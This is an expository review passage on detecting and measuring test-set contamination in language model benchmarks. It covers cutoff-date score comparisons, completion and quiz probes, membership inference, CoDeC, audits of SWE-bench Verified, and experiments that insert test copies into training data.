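Even that is uncertain. If the model had the same 6.6% chance of getting each unfinished 2025 problem right, it would get all 19 wrong about a quarter of the time. In an earlier run on the same 200 problems, it got 18% of its unfinished answers right on the easiest third and none of 41 right on the hardest third. Memorised answers should have helped with some of the hard problems too. The model may instead have worked out the easier answers and then kept checking them until it ran out of tokens.

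On the other hand, a model that partly remembers a solution may finish reasoning sooner, so exposure could have raised the finishing rate on older problems. Exposure is plausible, since *Seirênes* (2026) notes that public training collections such as NuminaMath 1.5 may contain AIME 2024 problems. The study shows which answers produced the gap, but it can't show whether the model finished more of the older problems because they were easier or because it partly remembered their solutions.

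The gap is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 40 points, because there were only 30 new problems. The researchers made the model always choose the most likely next token, which DeepSeek advises against because it can cause repetition. With the recommended settings, the model might have finished more problems in both groups.

### A drop at the model's own cutoff

A drop in a model's score is much better evidence of memorisation if it occurs at that model's own cutoff and not at other dates, since harder problems should lower the scores of several models at once.

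Zhang and Stadie checked this with 1,055 dated problems from LiveCodeBench. They compared each model's scores on problems from the 160 days before and after several dates, and subtracted the change in scores for models with 2025 cutoffs. GPT-4o dropped by 9.0 points at its cutoff in October 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 9.5 points at its cutoff in April 2024. Neither had a statistically significant drop at any of the other five dates. Claude's estimated drop at December 2024 was larger, at 12.8 points, but the data ended soon afterwards and the interval ran from −23 to +33.

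Given these results, harder problems are unlikely to explain the score drops that LiveCodeBench first reported. GPT-4's scores were associated with the number of GitHub copies only for problems from before its cutoff. This is strong evidence of memorisation because difficulty is unlikely to explain that pattern either.

The adjustment can also remove a suspicious drop. Five models did better on forecasting questions from before the chosen date than on later ones, but none of the differences was significantly positive after Zhang and Stadie subtracted the change in GPT-5's scores. The estimate depended on the control model. When they used the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo instead, the estimate for their main model rose to 0.055, about the size of the drop they had deliberately created in the Qwen experiment.

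### Why a steady score is hard to interpret

*ALE-Bench* (2025), a test based on long programming contests, is a typical example of the second inference. It found no notable change in performance around the models' cutoffs and took this to suggest "minimal contamination effects". *InteractBench* (2026) uses a similar check on newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and finds no sudden change. But each point on its plot is the average score on all problems from a given year onwards, so neighbouring points share many problems, which would smooth out a drop.

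Zhang and Stadie prove that scores and dates alone can't show how much memorisation contributed. For an exam, the argument is:

old score = score the model would get unaided + gain from exposure

The evaluator sees only the total score, not how much of it came from exposure to the questions. If a model scores 70% on both the old and the new exam, exposure may have added nothing. Or the old exam might have been harder, and the model would have scored only 60% on it without the 10 points that exposure added. Using more questions would measure the total more precisely, but it wouldn't separate the effect of exposure from what the model would have scored without it. That takes outside information, such as a control model's results.

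### Questions written from dated papers

A steady score can also mean that a model saw the source of a question but gained nothing from it. Zhang, Petrui and colleagues (2025) may have found such a case in *RealMath*, where they used a language model to turn theorems from mathematics papers into questions with exact answers. For example, one theorem is that there are n²/4 + 1 permutations of a certain kind when n is even, and the question is how many there are.

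Three models did better on questions from 2025 papers, which came out after the models' training cutoffs, than on questions from 2022 papers. The researchers doubted that mathematics had become much easier. They suggested that the training data contained a lot of mathematics from shortly before the cutoff, which made the topics of recent papers more familiar.

*Test of Time* extends this work to 20,277 mathematics and physics papers from May 2023 to June 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote questions that need more than five steps of reasoning, and GPT-4.1 removed trivial questions and duplicates. People then rejected 47 of the remaining 1,690, which left 1,643 questions from 1,098 papers. The researchers tested eight models on these questions without web search, two from each of four developers.

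| Model | Stated cutoff | Physics, before → after | Change in points | Mathematics, before → after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | October 2023 | 21.1% → 22.7% | +1.6 | 32.8% → 35.0% | +2.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | July 2024 | 21.8% → 26.2% | +4.4 | 33.0% → 35.8% | +2.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | August 2024 | 21.6% → 26.7% | +5.1 | 27.9% → 29.4% | +1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | 33.3% → 39.2% | +5.9 | 39.3% → 42.4% | +3.1 |
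| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | 15.1% → 15.5% | +0.4 | 24.4% → 19.2% | −5.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | August 2024 | 14.3% → 16.8% | +2.5 | 19.2% → 23.3% | +4.1 |
| o3-mini | October 2023 | 31.3% → 36.2% | +4.9 | 49.1% → 45.6% | −3.5 |
| o4-mini | June 2024 | 36.8% → 40.5% | +3.7 | 48.8% → 50.4% | +1.6 |

On average, scores were 2.19 points higher after the cutoff, with a 95% interval of 0.61 to 3.78. The researchers also compared scores from the two to five months on either side of each cutoff and found no consistent drop.

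Most of the rise came from physics, where scores rose by an average of 3.6 points. In mathematics the average rise was only 0.8 points, and two models scored lower after their cutoffs. Those two drops could easily be due to chance, because only about 200 to 260 of the mathematics questions predated those models' cutoffs. The overall interval is probably too narrow, because it was calculated as if the 16 changes were independent, even though all the models answered the same questions. If the later questions happened to be easier, most of the scores would rise together.

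### Filling in blanks from the same papers

The researchers suspected that the new wording kept models from recognising the papers. To test this, they removed five terms from each paper's abstract and asked models to fill in the blanks. For example, one abstract defines "the symplectic Schur process", and the model had to supply "symplectic".

A separate copy of o4-mini judged whether each answer was correct. The researchers also used ROUGE-L and BLEU, two automatic measures of how closely the wording of an answer matches the original. These are the results for the papers used in *RealMath*, with changes in points:

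| Model | Correct before cutoff | Correct after cutoff | Change | Change in ROUGE-L | Change in BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 33.86% | 30.03% | −3.83 | −3.85 | −2.02 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 48.14% | 42.89% | −5.25 | −5.22 | −3.04 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.07% | 41.53% | −3.54 | −4.98 | −6.60 |

And these are the results for 400 papers from the newer collection:

| Model | Correct before cutoff | Correct after cutoff | Change | Change in ROUGE-L | Change in BLEU |
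|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 49.70% | 49.00% | −0.70 | −0.25 | −0.30 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40.00% | 37.70% | −2.30 | −1.99 | −0.28 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 34.20% | 32.70% | −1.50 | −0.57 | +0.51 |

The second set of drops is weak evidence. With 2,000 blanks, chance could produce a difference of about 4 points in either direction, and the true uncertainty is larger because blanks from one abstract are related. The first set shows larger drops, but it compares papers from 2022 with papers from around the start of 2025, so some of the later abstracts may use terms that hardly existed before the models' cutoffs.

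### Rewriting programming and news questions

The researchers then had o4-mini rewrite 400 LiveCodeBench problems, changing the names, the setting and the test values but keeping the method of solution. For example, a problem about two numbers in an array became one about two weights in a list. GPT-4 and GPT-4o no longer showed a clear drop on the rewritten problems.

If the original drop came from memorisation, rewriting the problems should have lowered scores on the old ones and left scores on the new ones about the same. If scores on the new problems rose instead, the rewriting probably made them easier. Rewording can change a test's difficulty, as Xiao and Cheng found with HellaSwag. *Test of Time* reports that the drop disappeared after rewriting but doesn't discuss which scores changed.

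On multiple-choice questions about news events from Wikipedia, rewriting reduced the drops in score after the cutoff but didn't always remove them. GPT-3.5 Turbo's drop went from 2.65 points to 0.62 and GPT-4o mini's from 7.59 to 4.99, while GPT-4's drop of 1.04 became a rise of 2.81. The original drops could have occurred without memorised questions, because the models couldn't have read about events after their cutoffs. GPT-4's loss of only about one point on those events is more surprising, and suggests that many answers could be guessed from the options.

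### Tracing an answer to its source

*Test of Time* also looks for the papers' influence inside a model. An influence function estimates how much more or less likely a model would be to give a certain answer if one training document had counted slightly more in training. Retraining the model for every document would be far too expensive, so researchers use an approximation:

influence of a document ≈ −∇f · (G + λI)⁻¹ · ∇L

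Here ∇f is the direction of parameter change that makes the answer more likely, and −∇L is the direction in which training on the document moves the parameters. The influence is high when the two directions agree. The matrix G accounts for some parameter changes affecting the output more than others, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a constant that keeps the calculation stable.

The researchers used OLMo 2 7B, whose training data is public, and chose 40 papers from that data. They wrote one fill-in-the-blank question and one reasoning question for each paper, then ranked 10,000 training documents, including the 40 papers, by influence on each answer.

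| Question type | Source paper ranked first | Source paper in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in the blank | 77.5% (31 of 40) | 100% (40 of 40) |
| Written by a language model | 17.5% (7 of 40) | 25.0% (10 of 40) |

*Test of Time* interprets this as evidence that the model recalls the paper when it fills in a blank but much less when it answers a written question. Even so, 17.5% is far above the 1 in 10,000 chance that a random ranking would put the source first, so some of the written questions still had a detectable link to their source.

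The gap between the two rates may partly reflect how the method works. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) put the same questions into several answer formats and compared the directions in which each version pushed a model's parameters. The similarity was about 0.4 between different tests in the same type of format, but near zero between versions of the same test in two different types. They used post-training examples and a simpler measure than the one in *Test of Time*, but if that method also responds to form, it would favour a blank surrounded by the paper's own sentences.

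Influence functions can also miss relevant documents. In *Under the Influence* (2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues trained small models with and without the sentences that linked two parts of a fact, such as a country and its capital. For facts that a model learned only when it had those sentences, at most 35% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both parts. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) found that such methods identified fewer of the known source documents as tasks became more complex, though simple word matching still worked well. A paper could therefore have influenced a written answer without ranking near the top.

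Answers to reasoning questions may also depend less on any single document. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on two models' answers. The top 500 documents contained the answer for 55% of factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. The most influential documents for reasoning questions often showed a method, such as code for calculating the slope of a line. OLMo may likewise have used general methods to answer the written questions, in which case the source paper would rank low even if its wording was no obstacle.

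### What the argument establishes

*Test of Time* makes a good case that the form of a question can affect whether scores drop after the cutoff. Its argument that rewriting stops models from recalling the papers is less convincing, because a model can fill in a blank by remembering a phrase, whereas the written questions require several steps of reasoning. Reading an abstract may therefore help a lot with the blanks and hardly at all with the written questions.

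The later questions may also have been easier. The researchers suggest that the growing number of papers may include more trivial results, and they call the rise in scores an open puzzle. If exposure added 3 points to the earlier scores but easier questions added 5 to the later ones, scores would still rise by 2 points after the cutoff. The study made no adjustment for difficulty that could rule this out.

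Suppose, though, that having a paper in the training data gives a model no advantage on new questions about it. Equal scores before and after the cutoff then can't show whether the paper was in the training data, but they also need no correction for exposure. A test maker could write new questions from old papers or textbooks instead of waiting for new material. Zhang and Stadie similarly suggest that rewriting a question reduces score inflation because the model can use less of the information it recalls.

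This doesn't apply in the same way to an old exam whose exact questions and answers are online, because a model that recalls an answer can repeat it. The steady scores on medical licensing exams are therefore better evidence that memorised answers added little than steady scores on newly written questions would be. They still don't show that the exams weren't in the training data, and *Test of Time* itself says that the lack of a drop doesn't rule out contamination.

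The table sets out the four possible results of comparing a pre-cutoff exam with a post-cutoff one.

| Result | What it supports | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| A drop, with no difficulty adjustment | The model did worse on the new exam, perhaps because of memorised answers | Harder questions, unfamiliar facts, new topics or formats, unfinished answers, or chance |
| A drop that remains after adjustment and is too large for chance | Exposure probably raised the old score, especially if the drop occurs at the model's own cutoff | A poorly matched control model, or a drop that exaggerates the benefit of exposure |
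| No drop, with no difficulty adjustment | There is no direct sign that exposure raised the old score | An easier new exam that hides the benefit, or too few questions to detect it |
| No drop after adjustment, with a narrow interval | Memorised answers probably added little to the old score | Exposure that didn't help, a score too near full marks to rise, or a wrong cutoff that puts both exams in the training data |

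## What other evidence shows that a model has memorised a test?

Evaluators can check a comparison of scores on old and new exams by looking for signs that the old exam was in the model's training data. They can search the training text for the exam's questions, test how much of the exam the model can reproduce, or examine the probabilities the model assigns to the exam's text.

### Searching for the questions

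In text matching, the evaluator breaks each question into short runs of words or characters and looks for them in the training data. Usually only the developer can do this, though a few open-weight models have public training data.

Short runs of matching words cause false alarms. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens in the Pile, a public text collection whose makers held some texts back from training. They searched the training texts for every seven-word run in the held-back texts. On average, they found 32.5% of the runs from Wikipedia articles, 39.3% from scientific papers on arXiv and 76.9% from computer code. The eight-word matches for 99% of MedQA are weak evidence for the same reason. Longer runs, such as the 50 characters in OpenAI's check of GPT-4, cause fewer false alarms but miss more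 reworded questions.

To check whether chart questions from CharXiv were in its pretraining data, Anthropic picked questions with distinctive answers and searched all of the data for exact matches. Choosing distinctive answers reduced the risk of false alarms. The method works less well when the answer is a common word or a small number.

People without the training data can search the web for the test questions instead. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) automates this for multiple-choice tests. It sends a question and its correct answer to Google, and GPT-5 then judges whether the results contain the question itself rather than only the relevant fact.

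The researchers compared the program's results with those of people who had searched for 229 questions by hand. When the program reported a match, it was right 86% of the time. But the published figures imply that it found only about 56% of the questions that people found. A match is therefore much more informative than a failure to find one.

The program found online copies of 47% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions. Balepur and colleagues also report that, across the tests they examined, models tended to do better on questions that were online. Seeing the questions during training may have helped, but widely posted questions may also be easier.

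### Asking the model to finish a question

An evaluator can also show a model the start of a question and ask it for the rest. This only requires sending prompts, although a hosted model may refuse to reproduce text that might be copyrighted.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and Meta's Llama 3.1 the beginnings of test problems to complete. One problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 older contest problems, begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Given only those words, Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the problem exactly ("it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?") and then the correct answer, 7. Llama wrote a different problem about divisors.

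The table shows how often two models of similar size completed a problem word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, first 60% shown | Llama 3.1 8B, first 60% shown | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, first 80% shown | Llama 3.1 8B, first 80% shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (500 problems) | 54.6% | 3.8% | 65.8% | 17.8% |
| AIME 2024 (30) | 20.0% | 0% | 56.7% | 13.3% |
| AIME 2025 (30) | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 10.0% |
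| Minerva Math (272) | 0.4% | 0% | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 (100) | 0% | 0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The last two columns show why an evaluator shouldn't reveal too much of the question. When given 80% of each AIME 2025 problem, Qwen completed five of the 30 and Llama completed three, probably because the last few words are easy to guess. When given only 60%, neither model completed any.

Qwen's training data most likely contained many of the MATH-500 problems, because guessing can't explain its 54.6% on that test. Llama was given the same openings and rarely completed them. Qwen is the stronger mathematics model and might be better at guessing how a problem ends, but then it should also have completed some problems from the newer tests. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found the same contrast between Qwen2.5 and Llama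 3 on older mathematics tests.

Models can't always complete problems from old tests. Qwen completed only one of the 272 problems in Minerva Math, a test from 2022, when given the first 60% of each. The training data either lacked the test or contained too few copies for the model to learn the wording.

Wu and colleagues also checked whether the model's continuation contained the correct answer. When shown only the first 60% of each problem, Qwen produced the answer for 53.6% of MATH-500 problems and 2.0% of LiveMathBench problems, compared with 2.4% and 1.0% for Llama. A model that has reconstructed a problem can then solve it, so the 53.6% doesn't measure how many answers were memorised. In the examples the researchers inspected, Qwen usually wrote out a coherent solution. It may have remembered the solution too, but the check can't show whether it needed to do so to get the answer.

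The study began with a surprising result from reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training that makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. Other researchers had found that Qwen2.5's MATH-500 score rose even when the rewards were random or wrong, while Llama gained little or nothing. Wu and colleagues attribute much of Qwen's rise to the model adapting to the chat format. To test whether memorisation explained the rest, they repeated the training with newly generated arithmetic problems and found that only correct rewards produced steady improvement. They concluded that random rewards had helped Qwen retrieve memorised answers. But these long calculations are a different task from contest problems, so this experiment is weaker evidence of contamination than the completion rates.

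### Hiding an answer option or a tool

An evaluator can also hide a wrong answer option and ask the model to supply it, as in the earlier check of MedQA. A model can't work out the exact wording of a wrong option from knowledge of the subject alone, so an exact match suggests that it memorised the question.

However, some hidden options are easy to guess. The options for Maya's pens were 14, 19, 24 and 29. If the evaluator hides 24, a model can infer it from the steps of five between the options. It might also produce 24 as the answer someone would get if they forgot to subtract the five pens. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025) point out in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* that checks of this kind also tend to miss a lot of contamination.

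Anthropic used a similar idea for BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. Claude Mythos Preview still got 24.0% right without web access or a chance to reason before answering. The model reached some of those answers through long deductions from what it knew, so Anthropic also counted only the short responses, of which 15.1% were correct. Anthropic considers 15.1% a better upper limit on how much of the test the model had memorised.

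### Picking out the original wording

Golchin and Surdeanu's *Data Contamination Quiz* tests whether a model can recognise a question from a dataset, which is easier than reciting it. The model chooses from five options: the original question, three versions with some words replaced by synonyms, and "none of these". It replies with a single letter, so the quiz works through an ordinary chat interface and often avoids the filters that stop models from reproducing copyrighted text. The quiz uses 100 questions per dataset, and GPT-4 writes the altered versions.

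Models tend to favour some letters over others, which would distort the result. The researchers first give a quiz in which all four versions are altered and note which letters the model picks less than a fifth of the time. They then put the originals in each of those positions in turn. The best score is their upper estimate of contamination, and they adjust it for chance to get the lower one:

lower estimate = (score with the original − score without it) / (1 − score without it)

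If the model picks B for 10% of questions when B is an altered version and for 60% when B is the original, the upper estimate is 60% and the lower estimate is 0.5 / 0.9, or about 56%.

Even the lower estimate may be too high. Taking the best result from several positions favours lucky results, and a model might choose the original because it reads more naturally than a version with substituted synonyms. The evaluator can check this by giving the same kind of quiz on an exam published after the model's training cutoff, which the model could not have memorised. Golchin and Surdeanu report that their quiz finds much more contamination than asking models to reproduce the text. The quiz may be more sensitive, produce more false positives, or both.

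### Membership inference and the problem of dates

Some checks use the probabilities a model assigns to existing text instead of the model's own output, so they are mostly limited to open-weight models. Membership inference is an attempt to tell from these probabilities whether a particular text was in the training data.

The simplest method treats accurate prediction of a text as a sign that the model has seen it. But models also predict simple or repetitive text well, so other methods adjust for this by comparing the result with another model's predictions, with the same model's predictions for slightly altered copies, or with how far a compression program can shrink the text. A method called Min-K% uses only the words to which the model gave the lowest probability, because a text it has seen should contain few very improbable words.

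Duan and colleagues tested five methods for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data, using models trained on the Pile. They measured how often each method ranked a random training text above a random held-back one, where guessing would give 50%. No method reached 60% on any type of text except computer code. The models had typically gone through their huge training data only about once, and the held-back texts shared many phrases with it. When the researchers changed a few words in a training text, the methods confidently classified it as unseen.

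Earlier studies had reported much better results, many of them on a collection called WikiMIA. Its "seen" texts are Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, and its "unseen" texts are about events from 2023 onwards. A method could therefore succeed by telling old texts from new ones.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed that the WikiMIA texts can easily be sorted into seen and unseen without using a language model. At a setting that mislabelled 5% of the unseen texts as seen, the best published method identified 43.2% of the seen texts. A method that looked only at the dates mentioned in each text identified 52.3%, and a simple classifier based on the text's words identified 94.7%. Neither of these two methods consults the model, so neither can be detecting what it trained on.

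They beat the best published results on all eight collections examined, though some margins were small. Even texts posted one month apart differed. Papers posted on arXiv in March 2023, the month of GPT-4's release, were about 25 times as likely as February's to contain the term "GPT-4" or a phrase from a conference's submission template. *SoK* (2024), a review of the field, found strong differences between seen and unseen texts in all six collections it tested.

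*LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) tested methods such as Min-K% on two sets of Wikipedia texts that the models had never trained on, one older and one from after 2023. The methods still separated the two sets, so they were responding to when the texts were written. A newer version of WikiMIA changes only the dates, and *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) warns that this version probably has the same flaw.

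An evaluator who compared a model's probabilities for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 could make the same mistake, since the wording and topics may have changed between the two. An exam board could prevent this by publishing a random half of its new questions and keeping the other half private, so that the halves differed only by chance. Evaluators could then use the halves to test membership inference, and compare a later model's scores on them without adjusting for difficulty.

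### Does the model prefer the published order?

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, avoid relying on dates by comparing the published order of a dataset's questions with other orders of the same questions. If the dataset's makers shuffled 1,000 questions before publishing them, a model that has never seen the dataset would assign the published order a higher probability than other orders only by chance. A model trained on the published file may assign it a higher probability because it has partly memorised which question follows which.

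The evaluator joins the questions in their published order, measures the probability the model assigns to the whole text, and does the same for random orders. With 99 random orders, the published order has a 1 in 100 chance of getting the highest probability if the model hasn't seen the dataset. If the evaluator reports contamination only when the published order ranks highest, about 1% of unseen datasets will therefore be wrongly flagged. None of the other checks described so far controls false alarms in this way.

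Very strong evidence would require a huge number of shuffles, so the researchers developed a faster version. It splits the dataset into groups of neighbouring questions, 50 in their experiments. For each group, the evaluator calculates:

difference = log probability of the published order − average log probability of the shuffled orders

A standard statistical test then shows whether the 50 differences are above zero on average by more than chance would explain.

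To test the method, the researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on text that included ten test sets, each appearing between 1 and 100 times. The method detected every set that appeared at least ten times and sometimes one that appeared only twice. The researchers also applied it to four public language models and found little evidence of widespread contamination.

The order test can easily miss exposure. If a model was trained on the questions one at a time from forums, or from a reshuffled file, it won't have learned their published order. The test also requires the questions to be in an arbitrary order, and in many human exams they aren't. AIME problems get harder as the paper goes on, and medical exams may ask several questions in a row about one patient. A model might assign a higher probability to such an order without having seen the exam, so the guarantee against false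 alarms would no longer hold.

### CoDeC: does another question help?

Zawalski and colleagues, who work mainly at the chip company Nvidia, developed a method called CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context). It also needs the model's probabilities:

1. Measure the average log probability that the model assigns to the words of one question.
2. Put another question from the same dataset in front of it and measure again.
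3. Record whether the probability fell.
4. Repeat this for the other questions. The score is the percentage for which it fell.

If the dataset is new to the model, the model can learn from the extra question what the others are like, so the probability usually rises. A model trained on the dataset has already learned its style, and the extra text may interfere with its recall. The researchers treat scores above 80% as a sign of contamination, scores below 60% as no evidence of it, and scores in between as ambiguous.

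In the main trial, with 13 models whose training data is public, the method ranked a seen dataset above an unseen one 99.9% of the time. But the unseen datasets, which were chosen by date, also differed in kind from the seen ones. The seen data included Wikipedia and arXiv, while the unseen data included school mathematics problems, new articles and an internal chat log. The trial therefore has some of the same weaknesses as WikiMIA.

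Another experiment is more convincing because it tests the same data before and after models are trained on it. The researchers trained four models further on chosen datasets, and the scores consistently rose above 90%. But when they trained a model on part of MMLU, its score also became very high for MMLU questions it hadn't seen. A high score can therefore mean that a model was trained on very similar questions rather than the same ones.

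The developers of Qwen2.5 say they trained it on the training part of GSM8K but removed questions that overlapped heavily with the test part. One small Qwen2.5 model scored 100% on the training part and 27% on the test part, which is consistent with that account. The largest, with 72 billion parameters, scored only 45% on the training part, too low to count as evidence of contamination under the researchers' thresholds. The researchers expect large models to score lower because they think these models rely less on memorisation. But if the 72-billion-parameter model had the same training data, its low score didn't show that it hadn't seen the questions.

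The method can also raise false alarms. OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B scored above 99% on every dataset because it is so strongly adapted to chat that any text placed before a question, even a copy of the same question, lowers its confidence. Zawalski and colleagues recommend comparing several models on the same dataset, which helps to reveal such cases. An evaluator could also include a dataset that the model can't have seen.

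### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. Its reasons were that models had seen some of the solutions and that many of the automatic tests were faulty.

OpenAI looked for memorised solutions by having GPT-5 question three other models about every task. GPT-5 had the task's number and description, the original human-written fix and the tests. It had 15 turns to draw out details, and could change its approach after each reply. Another model rated how much new information each reply contained. For the strongest cases, OpenAI also checked whether GPT-5 had revealed too much. People reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

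All three models reproduced details of at least some tasks:

- GPT-5.2 received a task number and part of a sentence from the description. It named the right class and method and wrote the exact condition that the fix had added.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method, and quoted the four lines of code that the fix had changed and the programmer's comment above them.
- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task number. It gave details of the description and the exact pattern for checking usernames that the fix had introduced.

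Claude's answer is particularly hard to explain without recall, since many other comments would have fitted the code. GPT-5.2's answer is weaker evidence because the hint described the fault, and a programmer could have guessed much of the repair. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 500 tasks produced strong signs of recall, so the examples show that contamination exists but not how common it is.

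Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Verification*, had Claude Opus 4.6 solve the same three tasks in five separate sessions each. For two of them, it wrote the same fix in all five sessions, within six seconds and without visible reasoning. The fixes fitted the software's code, which the model hadn't been shown. For the third, which Opus 4.5 had quoted from, Opus 4.6 reasoned about the problem and wrote varied solutions. That result doesn't contradict OpenAI's finding, because a model that can recite a fix may not use it when solving the task.

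To look for faulty tests, which are a separate problem, OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the whole set. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. One required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

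These faults make contamination help a model more, as with the "edit_only" parameter. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Models questioned about it in the same way showed fewer and weaker signs of recall, and none reproduced a complete fix.

### Anthropic's memorisation filter

Six weeks later, Anthropic still reported a SWE-bench Verified score for Claude Mythos Preview, but added a check for memorised solutions. A Claude model compared each solution with the original fix and estimated the probability that the model under test had memorised it. Distinctive comments that matched counted as evidence, and so did identical code that could reasonably have been written another way. Similarities that any competent programmer would produce did not count. A simpler program also looked for long stretches of matching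 comments.

Anthropic then removed every task on which any attempt by any model looked memorised, and recalculated the scores. It repeated this at many levels of strictness because no single threshold is clearly right. Before filtering, Mythos Preview led Claude Opus 4.6 by 13.1 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, 24.4 on Pro and 9.5 on a multilingual version. At a threshold of 0.7, the filter removed between 8% and 15% of the tasks in each version. The lead shrank by at most 3.5 points.

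The result is good evidence that recognisable copying doesn't explain most of Mythos Preview's lead. It is less informative about the model's score of 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified. The model failed only about 30 of the 500 tasks on average, so it must have passed at least 50 or so of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers had found faulty. It may have inferred the missing requirements from the surrounding code or memorised them. The filter would miss a model that had memorised one required name and wrote the rest of the solution itself.

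The filter can also remove solutions that didn't depend on memory. On one task, Mythos Preview built and tested its own solution, then appeared to recall the original solution and reproduced the original's helper functions exactly. It might well have passed without recalling anything.

Anthropic found one sign that memory helped. As it loosened the filter and put suspicious tasks back, the scores of Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell, while Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. The suspicious tasks were therefore harder for the older models. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview may have memorised the solutions to some of them, but greater skill would produce the same pattern.

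## How much does seeing a test raise a model's score?

Researchers can directly measure how many points seeing a test adds to a model's score by deliberately putting test questions into the training data, then comparing models trained with and without them. They need this experiment because finding a test in a model's training data doesn't show how much it raised the score. Training a leading commercial model twice would cost far too much, so researchers use small models or add the questions late in a larger model's training.

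### Adding test questions on purpose

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues pooled questions from seven multiple-choice tests, including MMLU and HellaSwag, and split them into groups with the same mix of tests. They left 10,000 questions out of the training data and added the rest with their answers, scattering 4 to 144 copies of each through the data. The groups were otherwise alike, so a higher score on the added questions must come from having seen them in training.

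The table shows results for four models, each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. Researchers call this ratio "Chinchilla", after the model that made it popular.

| Parameters | Not in training data | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 80.7% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 89.2% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 93.0% | 96.1% |
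| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 91.9% | 95.4% |

Four copies raised the smallest model's score by 6 points and the largest model's by about 16. Bordt and colleagues didn't test single copies because preliminary trials had often shown a difference of only one or two points, which was too small to measure reliably. The paper gives the third group's number of copies as both 32 and 36.

These gains shrink as the model trains on more other text. For the smallest model, 12 copies added 18 points at twice the Chinchilla ratio but had no measurable effect at 15 times. Many models are trained well past the Chinchilla ratio, including OLMo 7B at 17.5 times.

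In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) found the same dilution with larger models. They trained pairs of models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. The two models in a pair had the same training, except that one also received inserted texts, including several test sets, in up to 256 copies. Memorisation depended on how often a text appeared relative to the size of the training set, so the same number of copies had less effect in the 500-billion-token set.

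### Tests that require a full solution

A model may need only a faint memory of a multiple-choice question to pick the right option, but it needs much more exposure to recite a whole solution. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured how much exposure this takes in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*. They trained separate models, with 34 million to 344 million parameters, on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the 5,000 test problems in MATH. Models trained on up to 10 copies scored about as well as those trained on none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped close to the maximum.

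A hundred copies is a lot for models this small. The MATH test has about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies made up roughly 2% of the largest model's training text. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need more than 200,000 copies to reach the same share, so the experiment is far from ordinary web data. The 200,000 figure doesn't predict how many copies would raise a large model's score, because large models can remember a text after fewer repetitions.

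The high scores came from recitation. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the models solved almost none of them, even after training on 316 copies of the originals. When they made the models choose words more randomly, the most exposed models' scores fell by a factor of up to 40, because a single wrong word can stop a model from reciting the rest of a memorised solution. But these models could hardly solve any MATH problems unaided, whereas a more capable model might remember only the key step and work out the rest.

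A single copy of the test made nearly all the models much better at predicting its text but didn't raise their scores. Methods that use a model's probabilities could therefore detect exposure that has no effect on its score.

### Forgetting

A model can also lose what it learned from a test as training continues. Bordt and colleagues gave a 124-million-parameter model all the inserted questions between 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens into its training, then continued with new text. After another 2.5 billion tokens, the model still did better on every group of inserted questions. After 12.5 billion, the advantage had gone, even for questions with 144 copies. Some of the advantage remained, however, when the researchers kept repeating the same 100 million tokens instead of using new text.

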